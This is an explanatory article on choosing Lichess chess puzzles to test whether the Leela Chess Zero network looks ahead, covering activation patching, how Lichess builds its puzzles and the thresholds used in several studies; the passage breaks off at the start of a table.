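# Designing chess puzzle datasets to isolate positions that require calculation

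## What it means for a chess position to require calculation

In chess, calculation means following specific future moves in the mind and judging the positions they lead to. Strong players choose many moves on sight because the position resembles others they know, and they calculate when that resemblance is not enough. In recent years, a few researchers have asked whether neural networks that play chess do anything similar in a single pass, meaning one run of the network from the board it receives to the move it outputs. To study this, they need positions that familiar patterns alone do not solve, and they find them by filtering large collections of chess puzzles. Their findings about the network depend partly on which positions the filter keeps.

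### Calculating and recognising

Grandmaster Speelman (2023), in *Rocking the boat*, describes choosing a move as a compromise between instinct and calculation. In a reasonably clear position, instinct and a few checks for blunders may be enough. Otherwise the player has to calculate further. In Speelman's account, the player finds candidate moves, the ones worth a closer look, for both sides and strings them together into variations, each a possible course of the game. A variation ends where nothing dramatic seems about to happen. The player evaluates the last position of each variation and normally chooses the line that comes out best when the opponent also plays well.

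Psychologists have a very similar list of steps, which *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* calls "look-ahead search". Researchers who study neural networks distinguish look-ahead from search, since a network might look ahead without searching.

Recognition relies on memory. According to chunking theory, an old and influential account of chess skill, players store typical configurations of three or four pieces in long-term memory, each linked to typical moves. Seeing one of these configurations on the board brings a move to mind without the player having to imagine the moves that follow.

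Researchers disagree to some extent about how far intuition gets a player. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reviews a study by Burns of blitz tournaments, where players have five minutes per game and little time to calculate. Players' rankings in blitz accounted for 64 to 81% of the variance in their rankings at slower chess, and Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast, intuitive processes. Blitz rankings left the other 19 to 36% unexplained. *Intuition in chess* describes an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes on a position. Stronger players proposed better first moves, but in complex positions players of every level tended to improve on their first idea with more thought.

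The type of position seems to explain much of the disagreement. Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions and recorded far more calculation than earlier investigators had, sometimes ten times as much. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports their conclusion that experts adapt, relying mostly on patterns when the position is simple or time is short. Even the decision to calculate depends partly on recognition. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that players train their intuition to spot the critical positions where time is well spent. Experimenters who want to observe calculation, in people or in networks, therefore need to choose positions carefully.

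### Counting a line in plies

Chess players usually count a turn by White and a turn by Black together as one move, but the papers on networks use "move" for a turn by one side only. The unambiguous word for a turn by one side is "ply". If the player to move needs n turns to finish a line, the line has 2n − 1 plies, so a "mate in two" takes three plies and a "mate in three" takes five. The 7th move in Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, is the seventh ply, which is the player's own fourth turn.

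Most of what follows uses a short example from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for this kind of dataset. It is White's turn, and Black's king is in the corner on h8 (the letter is the column and the number is the row).

1. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it.
2. Black takes the knight with the pawn, which is the only possible reply.
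3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate, because the pawn's capture has opened the column in front of the king.

The first ply is a sacrifice, in which White gives up a knight for a later gain. A count of the pieces after two plies would show White a knight down, and the sacrifice is good only because of the third ply.

These three plies are the position's principal variation, the best sequence for both sides from that point on. They are also a forced line, in which each side has only one reasonable ply at every step. A principal variation is often not forced. The starting position of the game has at least one best continuation, as every position does, but either player can choose among several decent alternatives at almost every turn. Researchers like forced lines because the first ply determines the rest. If White plays the knight to g6 intending to follow this line, the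 rook will go to h4, so an investigator knows which future ply to look for inside the network, and on which square.

The target square of a ply is the square where the moved piece lands. In the example, the target square is g6 for the first and second plies and h4 for the third.

### The network

Most of the research concerns Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. In tournament play, Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses the network to choose which ones to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches. The full engine looks ahead because its programmers wrote the search, so Jenner and colleagues set the search aside and studied the network by itself, with one pass per position. The network is still a strong player without search. A closely related and slightly smaller Leela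 network, also running without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs but short of the best humans.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Language models are also transformers, but they split text into tokens, while Leela treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. At every layer, each square has an activation, which is a list of 768 numbers, and 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Jenner and colleagues consistently found that the activation on a square such as h4 usually has something to do with that square, which makes the network unusually convenient to study. To investigate whether Leela uses the rook's future arrival on h4, researchers can therefore look in part at the activations for h4. More recent Leela networks also use one token per square, including the version with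 191 million parameters described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

The network's shared layers feed two output heads. The policy head scores every pair of start and destination squares, rules out illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that, for each position in a large set of games the engine played against itself, training pushes the policy head towards the moves that the tree search examined most, and the value head towards the game's actual result. The network therefore learns to reproduce in one pass the conclusions that a search reached in many. This makes some internal form of look-ahead plausible but does not establish it, because a network can learn to match the answers by some other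 method.

### Activation patching and log odds

Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations matter. They start with the puzzle and a corrupted position, which is a copy of the puzzle with one small change that makes the solution fail. In the g6 example, the change is on h6, a square in the column where the rook is supposed to give mate.

1. Run the network on the corrupted position and store all its activations.
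2. Run it on the original puzzle, but at one chosen square and layer replace the activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the pass continue as normal and read off the probability of the correct first ply.

If that probability falls sharply, the replaced activation held information that differed between the two positions and that the network needed. If it barely changes, either the activation held no such information or the network also had it elsewhere. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 activations to test.

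The choice of corrupted position determines what patching can detect. If the two boards differ in many ways, most activations differ too, and patching almost anywhere harms the model's output. Jenner and colleagues wanted a change that someone relying on a crude rule of thumb would overlook but anyone following the line of moves would notice.

Researchers report the damage in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Jenner and colleagues measured an average reduction of 1.88 at one important square. A reduction of that size divides the odds by e to the power 1.88, or about 6.6. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so its odds would fall to 1 to 6.6, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + 6.6), or about 13%.

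The same reduction in log odds lowers the probability less from a higher starting point. A ply at 90% drops to about 58%, but one at 99% drops only to about 94%, so the network still plays it. A large effect in log odds therefore does not always change the network's decision, but the scale allows a fair comparison between puzzles where the network was nearly certain and puzzles where it was not.

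### What might produce the right ply

Suppose Leela gives the knight's jump to g6 a high probability. There are several ways it could have arrived there.

The network may have used shallow heuristics, which are rules that apply only to the current board. For instance, checks near an exposed king are often good, and so are knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once), which have a recognisable geometry. A few hundred such rules, suitably weighted, might favour g6 even if nothing in the network represents a rook on h4. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar when they read off which move the network would prefer if it stopped after each layer. In one mate in two, the preference went from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks by layer 9 and a rook manoeuvre at layer 12. It settled on the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. The early preferences look very much like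 rules of thumb, and all of those moves lose. We can't tell from the sequence alone whether the last step is look-ahead or just a better rule.

These researchers use "look-ahead" to mean that the network uses information about future plies to choose the current one. In that sense, the mate on h4 would be part of why the network plays g6. This is a modest claim and requires only one line of play. In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) gives an example that would count, in which a network examines one promising line, finds it bad, and falls back on a safe alternative that it has not examined.

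Search is look-ahead that also compares different lines. A network doing search would follow the knight sacrifice, follow an alternative such as a quieter rook move, and choose the sacrifice by comparing where the two lines lead. This comes closest to what Speelman means by calculation, which involves considering several candidate moves and then choosing one. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line and made no claim about search, which Cruz took up later.

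A commenter on Jenner's post, p.b., suggested that the network may instead have stored the whole combination as a pattern. It would first learn that a knight on g6 tends to be strong when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-column. Later it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with this knowledge would need information about h4, so damaging that information would lower the probability it gives to moving the knight to g6, just as it would under look-ahead. Unlike look-ahead, though, this knowledge is specific to this family of positions and would not carry over to combinations that never appeared in the training games.

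A stored pattern of this kind can fit thousands of different positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks on about 530 million positions and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training, yet the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It cannot have memorized most of the answers, but it could still have relied on many such patterns.

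### Why ordinary positions cannot tell these apart

In an ordinary middlegame position where the opponent has just captured a bishop and a pawn can recapture, a heuristic that favours recaptures, a useful stored pattern and look-ahead search would all choose the pawn recapture. Each hypothesis about how the move was chosen gives it about the same probability, so the ratio between those probabilities is close to 1 and observing the move doesn't favour any of them. Adding a thousand similar positions doesn't help, because if each ratio is 1, their product is also 1.

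Quiet positions also make it harder to study look-ahead inside the network. When a position has several sensible continuations, researchers do not know which future square to examine. The network may also have less need for look-ahead in these positions. Jenner says the mechanisms he and his co-authors found are "much less prevalent in random states", though he calls this anecdotal. Averaging over a random sample could well hide a real effect, because the sample would include positions that do not require look-ahead.

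Tactical puzzles are better, but by less than one might hope. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a transformer with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles and Leela's policy head solved 88.6%, although Leela's policy head was more than 250 rating points stronger in games between the programs. Monroe and colleagues retested the transformer on the same puzzles, got 86.2%, and observed that the best networks are close to solving the whole set.

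The comparison favors the small network, which ran once for every legal move, while Leela's policy head ran once per position. The small network may also look ahead to some extent. Even so, a puzzle that nearly every network solves is poor evidence about how any one of them solves it, so Jenner and colleagues discarded the puzzles that a much weaker network could also solve.

### Required by which solver?

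Whether a chess position requires calculation depends on the solver as well as the position. A position requires calculation when the solver can't tell the right move from what they recognise at sight, or would choose a wrong one on that basis. The same position may therefore require calculation for one solver but not for another, or may stop requiring it for the same solver after ten more years of practice. By contrast, a position's legal moves, its principal variation, the length of that variation and whether it is forced all follow from the rules, and a strong enough engine can work them out.

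Jenner and colleagues chose the g6 example to illustrate a puzzle where look-ahead should matter, but p.b. would play the sacrifice instantly in any blitz game, after checking that the conditions of the pattern hold, and would not count that as looking ahead. A beginner who has never seen a knight sacrificed to open the column in front of a king would have to work through all three plies, and would probably reject the first move immediately because it loses a knight.

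Similarly, a weak network's failure on a puzzle does not show that Leela must calculate there. That conclusion assumes that Leela cannot recognise any pattern the weak network missed, but Leela has room for far more patterns. A network can also fail a puzzle after finding the solution partway through. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles, some of them immediate checkmates, where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer of Leela but later layers override it, making the final answer wrong.

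## Choosing a source of positions

Jenner et al. and Cruz both took their positions from the puzzle database of Lichess, a free chess site run by a charity. The database is in the public domain, and the download held 6,057,356 puzzles on 29 July 2026. Every puzzle comes with a solution line, so researchers get a principal variation without computing one. Filters can only remove positions, so any kind of position that Lichess leaves out will also be missing from the final dataset.

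### How Lichess makes its puzzles

The puzzles come from games that people played on the site.

1. Lichess goes through games that already have computer analysis, 600 million of them so far, and selects interesting positions.
2. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, analyses each selected position again, with a search of 40 million nodes (positions it visits along the way). The whole job has taken more than 100 years of processor time.
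3. A program checks that the solver, the player whose turn it is, has only one good move. It then plays the best line forward and repeats the check at each of the solver's turns.
4. Another program tags the puzzle with themes, such as a fork or a pin, and with its length and the phase of the game. Players later vote on many of the tags.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reimplementation of the third step. The program first looks for a checkmate within 15 moves in Stockfish's main line. If it finds one, only one move may lead to mate at each of the solver's turns before the last. If it finds none, it compares the best move with the second best.

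Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Two pawns matter a great deal in a level position and hardly at all to someone who is already a queen ahead, so the program converts the scores to winning chances before comparing them. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, give the formula for a score of c centipawns:

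w(c) = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) − 1

Winning chances run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a level position. According to Feng and colleagues, Lichess requires a gap of 0.7 between the best and second-best moves. If the best move leaves the solver two pawns ahead and the second best leaves them two pawns behind, the chances are 0.35 and −0.35, which is just enough. If the second-best move instead leads to a level position, the gap is only 0.35 and the position fails. A position also fails if the best move leaves the solver ten pawns ahead and the second best leaves them five ahead, because both moves win easily and the gap is only 0.22 (0.95 against 0.73).

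Since w never exceeds 1, the second-best move in a puzzle without a mate can't have winning chances above 0.3, or about 1.7 pawns. That move may still keep a small part of the solver's advantage, so Jenner and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that only one move maintains it.

The check has a bigger gap on the opponent's turns, when the program plays Stockfish's top choice without checking whether other replies are as good. The solution line may therefore not be forced. If the opponent has two equally good replies, the third ply may depend on which one they choose, in which case nobody could reliably predict it from the starting position. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues added their own test for some experiments.

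The last ply of a mating puzzle is another exception. Lichess accepts any checkmate when the solver can mate in one, so the final ply need not be unique. In a mate in two, this is the third ply, whose target square researchers want to find inside the network. Mates in two make up about a quarter of all three-ply puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say that the Lichess data guarantee a single winning move at each of the solver's turns, but in these puzzles the guarantee doesn't cover the last turn. A chess library can check that turn by counting the mating moves, without an engine.

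Feng and colleagues ran their own version of the uniqueness check on a million Lichess puzzles, with an easier threshold of 0.5, and 95.25% passed. Selkee and colleagues got 95.05%. Nearly all puzzles should pass an easier test, so some of the failures probably come from differences in engine settings and implementation. For a dataset of a few thousand puzzles, it seems worth rechecking every line with a current engine.

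### Reading the file

Each row of the download is one puzzle with eleven fields, of which FEN and Moves matter most. FEN is a standard text notation for a position. It lists the pieces row by row, then records whose turn it is and other details. Moves is a list of plies written as start and destination squares, so "e8d7" means the piece on e8 goes to d7.

FEN gives the position before the opponent's last ply, which people often overlook. That ply is the first entry in Moves, and the solution starts with the second. One of Lichess's sample rows has Black to move and lists e8d7, a2e6, d7d8, f7f8. The puzzle begins after Black's king moves to d7. White checks with the bishop on e6, the king retreats to d8, and the queen gives mate on f8. Moves has four entries, but the puzzle is a mate in two and has three plies.

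A researcher who overlooks this tests the network on a position where the wrong side is to move and the combination does not exist yet. Worse, the first entry in Moves, the opponent's blunder, then looks like the right answer, so the network scores a point for playing it. An unexpectedly poor score from a strong network is a good reason to check for this error.

The other fields include a rating, a popularity score, the themes and a link to the original game. Haque, Wei and Müller explain in *On the Road to Perfection?* that Leela's standard input is a sequence of recent positions, and researchers who want to supply that history can recover it through the link. They can also use the link to tell when two puzzles come from the same game. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on up to three million Lichess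 puzzles and split their data by game to keep near-copies of test positions out of the training set. Anyone who trains a classifier on a network's activations needs the same precaution.

### How many puzzles are long enough

Lichess also counts puzzles by tag on its *Puzzle Themes* page. In March 2026, the counts for the length tags added up to 6,350,668, which is more than the number of puzzles in the download four months later. A study should therefore report the number of rows in its file and the date of the download.

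| Length tag | Solver's turns | Plies | Puzzles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-move | 1 | 1 | 959,551 | 15% |
| Short | 2 | 3 | 3,250,095 | 51% |
| Long | 3 | 5 | 1,628,768 | 26% |
| Very long | 4 or more | 7 or more | 512,254 | 8% |

One-move puzzles can't test look-ahead because their solutions end after one ply. About 95% of them are mates in one. Removing all one-move puzzles leaves about 5.4 million puzzles.

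Solution length is a poor measure of how far the solver has to calculate. The program extends a line only while the solver has a single good move, so a line may stop before the gain appears on the board. One player on the Lichess forum complains that after solving some puzzles, they still can't see why the final position is winning. In such a case, the solver has to calculate past the end of the recorded line to justify the first move.

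The mixture of puzzles also changes over time. According to an older copy of Lichess' *Puzzle themes* page, 25% of the puzzles ended in checkmate when the collection had about 3.9 million. By March 2026 the share was 31%, because about 40% of the puzzles added since then were mates. Two studies that both use "the Lichess puzzles" may therefore start from rather different material.

### What the source builds in

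Nearly every puzzle begins just after a mistake. Hott, in *Proposing to expand puzzles’ possible types of scenario*, plotted 200 random puzzles by hand. In almost all of them, the solver was not doing especially well until the opponent made an error that left the solver clearly better. Even the eight puzzles Hott checked under the tag "defensive move" were about exploiting a blunder. The sample is small and informal, but it agrees with Lichess's description of its largest goal category, "crushing", in which the solver has to spot the opponent's blunder.

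Amateurs made most of these mistakes. Only 13% of the puzzles come from games with a titled player, and about 1% from games between two titled players. Leela was trained on games it played against itself, where pieces are presumably left hanging for no reason much less often. Its behaviour on Lichess puzzles may therefore partly reflect how it handles blunders that were rare in its training games.

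The database also contains only positions that have a solution. Human solvers know this and keep looking for one, but Leela's input doesn't indicate that one exists. A network trained on puzzles, like the one Razlighi and colleagues trained, can become biased toward combinations, so its results are not directly comparable with Leela's.

Uniqueness is the most selective property. When Feng and colleagues applied their test to a million positions from ordinary games, only 4.32% passed, compared with about 95% of the puzzles. Requiring a unique move excludes every position in which two good plans compete, and weighing such plans is a large part of what players mean by calculation. A unique move can also be very easy to find. For example, Lichess tags about 250,000 puzzles as "hanging piece", in which the solver captures an undefended piece.

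### Does the side to move always have an advantage?

Jenner and colleagues say that the player to move in a Lichess puzzle always has a winning move, but Lichess tags some puzzles "equality". In these, the solver comes back from a losing position to reach a draw or a balanced game, with a final score of at most two pawns. In March 2026, 43,030 puzzles had this tag, or 0.7% of the total.

An equality puzzle can pass the uniqueness test. If the best move leads to an exactly equal position, the 0.7 gap requires every alternative to leave the solver at least 4.7 pawns behind. Only one move avoids a losing position, so the solver may have to calculate as much as in a winning combination.

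The older count also shows about 43,000 equality puzzles, so almost none of the 2.5 million puzzles added since then have the tag. This fits a remark by Feng and colleagues that the generator rejects positions where the winning advantage is too small. In the older collection, which is close in size to the one Cruz used, equality puzzles made up 1.1%. If the later filters neither favoured nor avoided them, the 22,000 puzzles of Jenner and colleagues would include about 240.

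A group of that size is unlikely to change an average much. It could matter more in a study of the value head, where a researcher might assume that the right move gives a high probability of winning. The simplest solution is to exclude the tagged puzzles or analyse them separately.

### Other places to find positions

Ordinary game positions are plentiful. Lichess publishes a collection of standard games with 6.11 billion rows and a separate file of about 395 million positions that Stockfish evaluated in users' browsers. The only guarantee is that people actually reach these positions. In one analysis of a sample position from the evaluation file, the two best moves are worth 2.92 and 2.77 pawns, a gap in winning chances of about 0.02. A shallower analysis ranks a different move first, so a position like this does not determine a single future ply.

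Still, researchers can use the evaluation file to build a puzzle set with their own rules, such as rules that don't require a preceding mistake. They need records that list at least two lines, because a single line doesn't include the second-best move. They should also expect many easy answers. Feng and colleagues tested whether the unique moves they found were also counter-intuitive. Fewer than 1% of those in ordinary positions passed, compared with about 2% of those in Lichess puzzles.

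*Open sourced positional puzzles* is a small collection of 2,200 positions from Lichess games that falls between ordinary positions and tactical puzzles. Three very strong players helped choose positions in which the best move improves the solver's position without winning anything by tactics. These positions are suited to checking whether a result extends beyond combinations, though they rely more on human judgement about which move is best.

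Endgame tablebases are the only source with exact answers. A tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven. Haque and colleagues extracted lists of all winning, drawing and losing moves for endings with three and four pieces. A researcher can use such lists to select positions with exactly one winning move, without the risk that an engine has overlooked another. If the researcher then changes a position slightly, the new answer is also exact, as long as the new position is in the tablebase.

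They also recorded each position's "decision depth". For a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the longest such route to defeat after a losing move. Leela made few mistakes in these endings without search. With a king and pawn on each side, a strong version without search chose a move that changed the result in 20,884 of 4.7 million positions. Searching with 400 simulations per move reduced this to 423.

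In the ending of queen against rook, the network alone had higher error rates at depths with fewer positions, not simply at greater depths. The other four-piece endings gave similar results. Experience with similar positions may therefore explain much of Leela's accuracy, even when mate is far away. The main drawback of tablebases is that the boards are nearly empty. There is little to sacrifice, and the mechanisms researchers find there may not be the ones Leela uses in a crowded middlegame.

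Composed problems offer ideas that seldom occur in games, but Feng and colleagues found, using Stockfish, that some examples from chess books lacked a unique solution. Researchers can request specific themes when generating puzzles, but they have to reject many of the results. Even after further training, only 42% of the positions from Selkee and colleagues' model had both a unique solution and the requested themes.

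### Matching the source to the hypothesis

Lichess puzzles of three plies or more are the best starting point for testing the hypothesis that Leela represents a particular future ply. There are many of them, they use full boards, and each one supplies the ply to look for. They don't come with validation of the opponent's replies or the final mating move, so the researcher has to add it.

Estimating how often Leela looks ahead in normal play requires a random sample of ordinary positions. Filtering the puzzle database can't produce one, because the puzzle generator has already discarded most game positions. Tablebases are better for testing whether errors increase with the true distance to the end of the game, provided that the researcher also controls for how common each type of position is.

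Suitable positions are hardest to find for the hypothesis that Leela compares several lines, because each position must have at least two serious candidate moves. The uniqueness check removes the clearest cases, where both candidates are good, and leaves puzzles in which a second move looks plausible but fails. Cruz started from 4 million puzzles and used 609 to analyze alternative moves. Positions from the evaluation file with two or more strong lines would be a useful addition, although the researcher could no longer assume that each has a single right move.

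## Filtering positions with a weaker and a stronger network

Many Lichess puzzles are easy even for a small network. To find the ones where Leela might need to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues ran both Leela and a weaker network, Little Demon 2, on every puzzle. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, and Leela has about 280 times as many. A puzzle stays in the dataset if Leela solves it, Little Demon 2 does not, and the opponent's reply is obvious.

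### The three rules

The procedure starts from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles with solutions of at least three plies.

1. Set up the position at each of the solver's turns and run Little Demon 2 on it. Discard the puzzle if the network gives more than 10% to the correct ply at any of these turns.
2. Run Leela on the same positions. Discard the puzzle if Leela gives less than 50% to the correct ply at any of them.
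3. Set up the position after the solver's first ply, when it is the opponent's turn, and run Little Demon 2 again. Discard the puzzle if the network gives less than 50% to the reply in the solution.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remain. Jenner and colleagues say most of the others are removed because the small network can solve them. If the same rate held for the 5.4 million puzzles of three or more plies that Lichess had in March 2026, about 135,000 would remain. A researcher today could use much stricter rules and still have thousands of puzzles left.

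The five invented puzzles below all have three plies. The percentages are the probabilities that each network gives to the ply in the solution.

| Puzzle | Weaker network, 1st ply | Weaker network, 3rd ply | Weaker network, reply | Leela, 1st ply | Leela, 3rd ply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 94% | 88% | 97% | Kept |
| B | 34% | 5% | 90% | 95% | 98% | Discarded: the weaker network may find the 1st ply |
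| C | 3% | 4% | 85% | 41% | 90% | Discarded: Leela is unsure of the 1st ply |
| D | 4% | 7% | 38% | 76% | 83% | Discarded: the reply is not obvious |
| E | 3% | 62% | 96% | 81% | 99% | Discarded: the weaker network finds the 3rd ply |

Each percentage comes from a separate forward pass on a separate position. When Leela chooses the third ply in the g6 example, the pawn has already taken the knight, and Leela only has to find a mate in one. A high probability at that point shows that Leela can find the mate after the capture, but only tests on the network's activations can establish whether it had already accounted for that mate when it chose the first ply.

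### What each rule is for

The 10% limit removes puzzles that simple heuristics might solve. It is stricter than requiring the weaker network's first choice to be wrong, since puzzle B fails even if the network gives another move 50%. A puzzle can still pass when the network gives the solution more than an even share of the probability, which is about 3% in a position with 30 legal moves.

The same limit is stricter when the solver has fewer legal moves. If there are only eight, a network that rates them all equally gives each one 12.5%, and the puzzle fails. Such a puzzle passes only if the weaker network gives the right move less than an even share, which is most likely when that move looks bad. The limit therefore selects for moves that look bad as well as for moves that are hard to find, which probably contributes to the large number of sacrifices in the dataset. A limit relative to the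 number of legal moves, such as twice the even share, would treat positions with many and few legal moves more alike.

The rule for Leela requires it to play the solution because otherwise there would be no particular reason to expect the solution's later plies to appear in its activations. Leela might be looking ahead along another line, but researchers would not know which future square to examine. A probability above 50% also guarantees that the correct ply is Leela's first choice. However, the rule excludes positions where Leela has no clear preference between two good moves, as well as those it gets wrong. Cruz needed positions of the first kind to study alternative lines, so he replaced the rule for that experiment. Leela had to give at least 30% to each of two first plies, and at least 70% to the second and third plies that followed each of them.

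Requiring the opponent's reply to be obvious makes the third ply predictable from the start. If the opponent has two reasonable replies, the solver's next ply may depend on which one is played, and then no probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) could reliably predict it. According to Cruz, an obvious reply also keeps the analysis focused on how Leela handles the solver's plies.

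The rule uses the weaker network, even though Leela is far better at finding the best reply, because the reply has to be obvious. Leela might give 95% to a reply that it found only by looking ahead from the opponent's side, and the puzzle would then contain a second calculation that could be hard to separate from the first. When a network with 390,000 parameters also gives the reply a high probability, a simple heuristic such as "recapture the piece" is probably enough to find it.

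An obvious reply is not always forced. Little Demon 2 may give 80% to a recapture because recaptures are usually right, even when a quiet king move is equally good. An engine can catch these cases by comparing the opponent's two best replies. Using both tests makes sense because the engine checks that the opponent has only one good reply and the weaker network checks that this reply is easy to see. When there is only one legal reply, as in the g6 example, the puzzle passes automatically because the network has to give that reply 100%.

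### Two accounts of the thresholds

Later papers describe the same dataset with different numbers.

| Account | Weaker network, solver's plies | Weaker network, reply | Leela | Puzzles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | At most 10% on every one | At least 50% | At least 50% on every one of the solver's plies | 22,500 |
| Cruz | Under 5% on the first | Over 70% | At least 50% on the first three plies, including the reply | 22,000 |
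| Sandmann and colleagues | Under 5% on the first | Over 70% | Solves the puzzle | 23,601 |

Each version rejects some puzzles that the other accepts. Puzzle E fails the published rules because the weaker network easily finds the third ply. It passes Cruz's version, which checks only the first ply, assuming that Leela also gives the reply a high enough probability. A puzzle with 8% on the first ply and 60% on the reply can pass the published rules but fails Cruz's.

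The 5% and 70% thresholds probably produced the released dataset. Cruz worked from the released code and describes keeping the "hardness threshold" at 0.05 and the "forcing threshold" at 0.7, which sound like settings in a program. Sandmann and colleagues applied these thresholds with the same weaker network and got about 5% more puzzles than the original. A small difference is expected because they used the version of Leela that also receives earlier positions from the game, while Jenner and colleagues used one they had retrained to work without them.

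The g6 example also fits this reading better. Under the published rules, Little Demon 2 would have to assign a probability of at most 10% to the rook's checkmate on h4, and even a small network would probably assign more than that to a mate in one. None of this is conclusive, because other combinations of thresholds could leave a similar number of puzzles.

The released files allow a more direct check. HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, the code published with the original paper, includes a script, make_puzzles.py, that rebuilds the dataset. The dataset and the weaker network can also be downloaded. Running the network on the 22,500 surviving puzzles would give the highest probability it assigns to a correct first ply and the lowest it assigns to a reply. If the real limits were 5% and 70%, the probabilities would stop abruptly at those values. If the first-ply limit were 10%, many puzzles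 would fall between 5% and 10%. The third-ply probabilities would also show whether the hardness rule covered all of the solver's turns or only the first.

Applying that rule only to the first ply seems better. The aim is to find positions where the solver must look ahead to choose the current move, and an easy third ply is compatible with that aim. It may help, because it gives the network a clear continuation to represent. Requiring every ply to be hard removes combinations with a surprising first move and an obvious finish, which include many of the clearest examples of a move that makes sense only because of what follows.

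### How the thresholds were chosen, and how to test them

Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and adjusting the rules until the results seemed "interesting" to them. They did not tune the thresholds on their interpretability results. If they had tried ten thresholds and kept the one with the largest effect, that effect would have been large partly by chance. But the thresholds still depend on a few people's sense of what makes a puzzle interesting, and chess players tend to find surprising sacrifices more interesting than accurate defensive moves.

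Feng and colleagues used a similar filter in their work on generating creative puzzles. They count a position as counter-intuitive when strong engines solve it and weak ones do not, and they tuned this measure with human feedback. The share of Lichess puzzles that passed, 2%, is close to the 2.5% that Jenner and colleagues report, but the rules differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

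With about 22,500 puzzles, the average effect at the third ply's target square was 1.88 in log odds, with a margin of error of only 0.04. That margin doesn't account for how the effect might change with a different filtering threshold. Researchers can test other thresholds fairly easily, since HumanCompatibleAI provides both the unfiltered puzzles and the weaker network.

1. Run both networks on all the unfiltered puzzles and save the probabilities instead of a simple pass or fail.
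2. Sort the puzzles into separate bands by the weaker network's probability for the first ply, for example under 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 30% and over 30%. Keep the other rules fixed.
3. Draw the same number of puzzles from each band, matched on the probability that Leela gives to the correct first ply.
4. Repeat the patching experiment in each band, then do the same with bands for the reply.

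The bands need to be separate because a set with a limit of 10% contains every puzzle from the set with a limit of 5%, so the two results would look similar whatever effect the threshold has. With 2,500 puzzles in a band, the margin would grow from 0.04 to about 0.12 if the spread of effects stayed the same, which is still small compared with 1.88.

Matching on Leela's probability is necessary because an intervention has less room to reduce a probability that is already low. Sandmann and colleagues gave this reason for the somewhat smaller effects they found on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Without matching, a band of harder puzzles could show weaker effects just because Leela assigns lower probabilities there.

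If the effect shrinks steadily as the weaker network's probability rises, the filter picks out positions where information about the third ply matters more. If the effect is about the same in every band, the filter may be unnecessary for this experiment, perhaps because Leela uses the same information in easy puzzles too. An effect that appears in only one narrow band would be more worrying, because the published result would depend on a fairly arbitrary choice.

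Jenner and colleagues also use Little Demon 2 to choose the corrupted positions, and they reject any change that lowers its log odds for the correct ply by more than 0.2. When the weaker network already favours the solution, it may be harder to ruin the solution without changing the network's output, so the easy bands could lose more puzzles at this stage. A study should report how many puzzles each band loses. If it replaces the weaker network in the filter, it should at first keep Little Demon 2 for choosing the corrupted positions, so that only one thing changes.

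Because seven-ply puzzles are scarce, Cruz loosened the thresholds for that dataset, which contains about 2,200 puzzles. The weaker network can give the first ply up to 20% probability, and there is no rule about the reply. Leela still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three plies, but the stated rules don't require it to find the fifth or seventh. Cruz found only a small effect at the seventh ply's target square and concluded that this was near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. That may be right, but easier puzzles, less forced lines or endings that Leela cannot find could also weaken the effect. Applying the same loose rules to three-ply and five-ply puzzles would show how much of the decline comes from distance.

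### What the filter can prove

The filter can raise the share of puzzles that Leela solves by calculation, although it doesn't show how Leela solved any particular puzzle. Suppose that Leela solves 1,000 puzzles, 900 by pattern and 100 by calculation, and that the weaker network solves 90% of the pattern puzzles and 10% of the calculation puzzles. The filter then leaves 90 of each, so the share of calculation puzzles rises from 10% to 50%.

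This result depends heavily on the two solving rates, which are unknown because nobody can label the puzzles in advance. Every case in the table starts from the same 1,000 puzzles.

| Pattern puzzles the weaker network solves | Calculation puzzles it solves | Pattern puzzles left | Calculation puzzles left | Share of calculation |
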